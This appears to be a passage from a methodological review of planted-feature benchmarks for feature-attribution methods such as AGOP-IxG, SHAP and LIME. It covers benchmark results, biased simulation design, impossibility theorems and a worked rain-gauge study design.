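This is gradient × input, with the input measured from its average and the gradient filtered through M_K. The benchmark has three tasks with 20 features each, of which five or six determine which of three classes a row belongs to. The table shows the average rank correlation with the answer key. For the interaction task, it also shows the share of credit given to irrelevant features.

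| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Credit on noise, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.629 |

LIME drops from second place on the linear task to last on the other two, as expected of a method that fits a linear formula. On the interaction task it puts close to 0.70 of its credit on noise, the share that would result from spreading credit evenly.

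The answer key for the two nonlinear tasks is the generator's slope multiplied by the input, which is the same form as AGOP-IxG. This similarity can't explain all of AGOP-IxG's lead, because plain gradient × input also has that form and comes last or next to last. On the linear task, the key is weight times distance from the average, which is also the interventional Shapley value.

The filter probably helps because it boosts features that matter in most rows, and in Katakam's generators the same few features matter everywhere. Suppose instead that a lender's model always responds to income but responds to collateral for only one applicant in ten. If, for one of those applicants, both slopes are 1 and both features are equally far from their averages, a key like Katakam's would give the two features equal credit. The filter would give income 5.5 times as much credit as collateral, because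 collateral matters for few other applicants. A benchmark containing features like collateral would test the method's main assumption.

Katakam attributes the low credit on noise to the method's discarding weak directions. In the run the paper details, however, the method kept 19 of the 20 directions on the interaction task, so its lead there must come mostly from the weighting.

The key also describes the generator, not the network. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained noise, so they must have memorised some of that noise, possibly with the help of the irrelevant columns. A method that filters out any dependence on those columns gets a better score, but an auditor would want to know about it. Katakam excludes misclassified rows because the network may have used other features there, but the network may have used them in the remaining rows too.

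### Choosing a generator after seeing the results

Generators are easy to change, so a researcher can keep adjusting one until a favoured method wins. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) demonstrated this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* with AINET, a method they invented for the purpose. AINET is an elastic net that penalises each feature according to its importance in a random forest. They had no reason to expect it to predict better than an ordinary elastic net on their data. They published a plan for the comparison in advance, and when they followed it, the two methods performed almost identically.

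They then made AINET look superior in three steps. First, they changed the generator so that few features mattered and one effect was nonlinear, which let AINET beat logistic regression in some settings. Next, they dropped the ordinary elastic net from the comparison. Finally, they reported only the settings with few positive cases per feature. Each step could be plausibly justified, for example by the need to keep an article short, and a reader of the final version could not have detected any of them.

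Pawel and colleagues stress that honest researchers can do the same without noticing. The questionable practices they list include tuning only one's own method, switching to a more favourable metric, and trying different random seeds. They recommend registering the plan, publishing the code, hiding the methods' names during the analysis, and working with people who know the rival methods. Someone could still run the study before registering it. They also want reviewers to ask for conditions in which a new method should fail. A planted-feature study can nearly always include such conditions, because the table of choices above shows where to look for them.

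*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) provides a planning scheme called ADEMP, which stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity a method is supposed to estimate, and in a planted-feature test it is the answer key. Writing it down separately from the generator would expose many of the mismatches described above. *Tidy simulation* (2025) uses the same checklist and notes that some models are incompatible with some generators.

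Morris and colleagues also recommend varying settings in combination where possible. Changing one setting at a time from a base case hides interactions between settings. For example, suppose a study varies correlation only on additive data, and varies the interaction share only with independent features. It would never test a correlated proxy that works through an interaction.

### What a pass or a failure supports

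As with the AttributionLab sanity check, one failure can refute a general claim of reliability, as long as the model has learned what the key assumes and the method is meant to estimate what the key contains. If a method passes with all 20 random seeds, one can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 14% of runs with the same generator, learner and settings, but this bound does not apply under other conditions.

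*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives a mathematical reason for this caution. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

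Suppose a user wants to know whether a prediction responds to small changes in a watermark. The user applies some rule to the scores and answers yes or no. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering no, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering yes, each for the least favourable model. The main theorem states that for any such rule

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip reaches 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

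Three models of the farm plots show how this happens. Each predicts the yield as a rain term plus fertiliser. In the first, the rain term is 2 × rain. In the second, it is 2 for plots with up to 2 cm of rain and 6 for wetter ones. In the third, it is 2 for plots with up to 2 cm and 12 − 2 × rain for wetter ones. All three fit the four plots exactly and give rain an interventional Shapley value of 2 on plot D. A little more rain there would raise the first prediction, leave the second unchanged and lower the third.

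The proof generalises this example. The score compares a prediction with predictions for other, possibly distant inputs, so a flexible model can behave the same way near one input and change elsewhere to give the score any value. The theorem therefore requires a rich class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and a baseline with data outside that neighbourhood. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores identify the model, or to the plain gradient, which reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change.

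Because a worst-case result might matter little if the bad models were rare, the paper also examines a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. It proves that under mild conditions the sign of the score doesn't match the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. In experiments with trained neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at finding the direction in which to change a feature and detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

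These theorems don't contradict good benchmark results. A benchmark tests the models that one training procedure produces on one kind of data, and its scores may be informative about those models. Extending the scores to other models requires an assumption about how they behave away from the case being explained. When the question is as specific as whether a watermark affects a prediction, the paper recommends changing the watermark and running the model again, many times if necessary.

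### Do synthetic rankings carry over to real data?

Many generators have no connection to real data. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics articles with simulation studies. Of the 97 that simulated data from a parametric model, 69 used parameters that were not based on real data.

Liu and colleagues tried to close the gap by imitating real datasets. For their wine data, they drew normally distributed features with the same correlations as 11 measurements of real wines, and labelled each simulated wine according to the most similar real ones. They then trained models on the real and the simulated data, and found that the models' explanations for the same real test wines were close. This is good evidence that the simulated data can stand in for the original, but it doesn't show that the same explanation method would score best on both, because they could not compute their metrics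 accurately on the real data. Normally distributed features also reproduce only the pairwise correlations, so the simulated data loses any more complicated dependence between the measurements.

The traffic-sign study used a rendering program from *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), which tested the program's realism against photographs of German signs. The traffic-sign study reports a fairly narrow gap between the rendered images and the photographs. This supports conclusions about how well networks classify signs and, somewhat less directly, conclusions about how explanations behave.

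Katakam tested the same five methods on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit card defaults. The test replaces each method's top-ranked features with their averages, retrains the network and measures how quickly accuracy falls. The table ranks the methods in each test. For the synthetic tasks, it ranks them by their rank correlation with the key.

| Method | Linear | Sparse and interaction | Income | Credit |
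|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient × input | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| LIME | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The method that ranked first on the synthetic data came last on the income data. The ranking from the interaction task has a Spearman correlation of −0.6 with the income ranking and −0.1 with the credit ranking. But the income and credit rankings also have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, so no synthetic ranking could have predicted both. On real data, the methods all scored about 0.4, within 0.01 of one another, so their order may mean very little.

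Katakam explains the change by noting that the synthetic tests score explanations of single rows, while the retraining test scores a global ranking. This is plausible, and one could easily check it by running the retraining test on the synthetic data. If AGOP-IxG lost its lead there, the cause would be the metric; otherwise it would be the data.

Ayad and colleagues found that the most stable method also changed with the dataset, and stability can be measured without knowing the true feature importances. A simple local surrogate model gave the most stable explanations on their synthetic data. Two versions of SHAP were among the most stable methods on real income data, and LIME was the most stable on German credit data. None of this evidence gives much reason to choose a method for real data by its rank on synthetic data. Specific weaknesses, such as LIME's trouble with interactions, have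 a known cause and are more likely to carry over to real data.

### A worked design

We can build a better test from the rain gauge by varying the strength of the proxy and the share of interaction separately. The cancellation table for the gauge varied only the share of interaction. All features are +1 or −1.

1. Draw rain R, with wet and dry equally likely. The harvest Y matches R 90% of the time.
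2. Draw the wiring Z, which is correct with probability q.
3. Set the gauge reading P to Z·R with probability r, and to the opposite otherwise.
4. Add seven columns of coin flips.

The proxy's strength is r. Interaction accounts for a fraction 4q(1 − q) of what the gauge and its wiring reveal about the harvest. The table gives the best possible accuracy when rain is hidden from the model.

| Interaction share | q | r = 0.80, reading only | r = 0.80, with wiring | r = 0.95, reading only | r = 0.95, with wiring |
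|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 74% | 74% | 86% | 86% |
| 50% | 0.854 | 67% | 74% | 75% | 86% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 62% | 74% | 68% | 86% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 50% | 74% | 50% | 86% |

These limits can be used to check whether the model has learned the proxy. At r = 0.95 and an interaction share of 75%, a model that reaches 80% accuracy must be using the interaction. A third strength, r = 0.5, serves as a control because the proxy then doesn't help the model predict the label.

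The researcher runs the whole grid twice, once with rain hidden and once with rain as a column. When rain is available, the gauge adds nothing, so the best model doesn't use it and is right 90% of the time. The gauge is therefore necessary only when rain is hidden, and a method that always or never assigns importance to it will fail in one half of the study. As long as r is below 1 and some gauges are miswired, every combination of rain, wiring and reading occurs in the data, so shuffling a column does not create impossible rows.

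Ten binary columns allow 1,024 possible inputs, so the researcher can run each trained model on all of them and calculate what it relies on, including both kinds of Shapley value and every interaction. This gives an exact model key without any assumption about what training produced. The researcher has to decide in advance how to turn the key into a list of used features. For example, a feature might count as used if flipping it changes the predicted probability by at least 0.05 on average. The researcher should also compare each method's output with the exact value of the quantity it estimates, to distinguish a poor estimate from a different definition of importance.

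Five learners would cover the main cases: logistic regression, logistic regression with the product Z·P as an extra column, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. Plain logistic regression can't learn the interaction, so its results show what a failure caused by the model looks like. Three strengths, four interaction shares, rain hidden or shown, and training sets of 1,000 or 10,000 rows give 48 versions of the data, and the five learners bring the total to 240 combinations. Running 100 seeds for each combination keeps the standard error of any pass rate at or below 5 percentage points and requires training 24,000 small models.

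Three artificial explanations should go through the same scoring. Random scores show how often a method would pass by luck. A ranking of the columns by their correlation with the harvest doesn't use the model, so it serves the same purpose as the edge filter in image tests. The exact answer from the 1,024 predictions should score perfectly, and if it doesn't, the scoring code has a mistake.

The results should include a separate column for models that fail the accuracy check. Dropping these models without reporting it would hide how often the test was possible, and deciding to drop them after seeing the scores is a practice that Pawel and colleagues warn about. The plan, code and pass marks should be public before the first full run, and whoever analyses the results should not know which method is which until the tables are finished.

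Morris and colleagues also suggest predicting the result for a combination outside the original runs and then testing the prediction. Here, the combination could be a strength of 0.9 with an interaction share of 90%. In a harder version, the inventor of a rival method would write a second generator, with continuous features and a different kind of interaction, and keep it private until the predictions are public.
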